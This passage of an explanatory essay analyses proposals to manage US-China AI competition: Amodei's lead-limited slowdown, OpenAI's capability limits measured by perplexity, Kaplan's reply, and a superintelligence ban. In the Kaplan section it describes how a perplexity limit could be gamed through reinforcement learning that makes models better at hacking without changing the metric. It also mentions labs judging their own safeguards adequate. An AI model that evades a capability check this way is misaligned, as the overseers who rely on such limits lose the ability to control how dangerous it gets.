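Amodei proposes that democracies slow down by no more than their lead, which doesn't require China's consent. His plan also answers the objection that slowing down would give the lead away, because the United States would slow down only until China caught up.

The present American lead would allow only a short slowdown if China didn't slow down too. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while China continues at full speed. After a year, they have made six months of progress and China has made twelve, so the two are level. A 12-month lead would allow two years at half speed. Estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from about four to eight months, so the government could also misjudge it. If it planned for eight months and the true figure was four, American companies would fall behind halfway through the slowdown.

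The slowdown might last longer than this, because if American companies released new models less often, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would slow down too. But they might use the time to find their own methods.

In Roussel and colleagues' terms, Amodei wants the leading state to pause a little even as the other state races. That requires no trust, but it also gives China no reason to slow down.

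OpenAI made a different proposal on November 30, 2026. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options for what comes next, so a lower number is better. An agreement could set an exact perplexity limit, which would be much easier to apply than a limit based on AGI.

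Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work with OpenAI and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push companies toward this kind of training, so models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

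American companies could adopt limits like these among themselves, but they would then face the same problem as a country that pauses alone. Extending the limits to Chinese labs would require someone to test unreleased models, and neither government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors in its best labs.

### Would an agreement end the competition?

| Arrangement | Does it need China's agreement? | What it limits | What continues |
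|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Nothing directly | All of the competition |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Yes | Major attacks that no person approves | Building military AI |
| Amodei's slowdown | No | American progress, until the lead runs out | The race at the frontier |
| OpenAI's limits | Only to bind Chinese labs | Capability, until labs show safeguards | Progress up to each limit, then beyond it |
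| A lasting ban on superintelligence | Yes | Superintelligence | Competition in markets and ordinary military AI |

Most of these arrangements would regulate the competition. OpenAI's could come closer to ending part of it, since Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If nobody ever found adequate safeguards, one of the limits would become permanent. But labs would have a strong financial incentive to decide that their safeguards were good enough.

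A lasting ban on superintelligence would stop the race to build it without producing a winner. That race is the only one between the two countries that might have an end point, and the others would continue. The US and China would still compete to sell chips and models to the same customers, and each would still worry about the other's drones.

Inspectors enforcing a ban would also have to keep looking for smaller and smaller secret projects as chips and algorithms improved. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s, but they could count silos in satellite photographs. A country that left an AI ban after ten years might also reach superintelligence much faster than it could have at the start, because chips would have improved. The loser of the race would then have less time to respond.

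Governments could make an agreement easier to keep by making defeat less frightening. In the simplified case, nobody gains by racing alone if W is 0.3 or less. A promise from each country to leave the other independent would lower W, if the other believed it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think governments would need very strong technical and institutional safeguards that don't exist yet to stop the winner from breaking such a promise once it had the more powerful AI.

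Nuclear weapons may already provide some of the reassurance that an agreement would. If a rival with better AI can't conquer a country that has enough surviving nuclear missiles, then losing the race would be expensive and humiliating but survivable. Washington could make Beijing more confident of this by leaving China's nuclear forces alone, and Beijing could do the same for Washington. Neither would have to open its AI laboratories to inspectors. But an American president would have to accept that China could always refuse American demands, and some people want to win the AI race specifically to take away China's ability to refuse.
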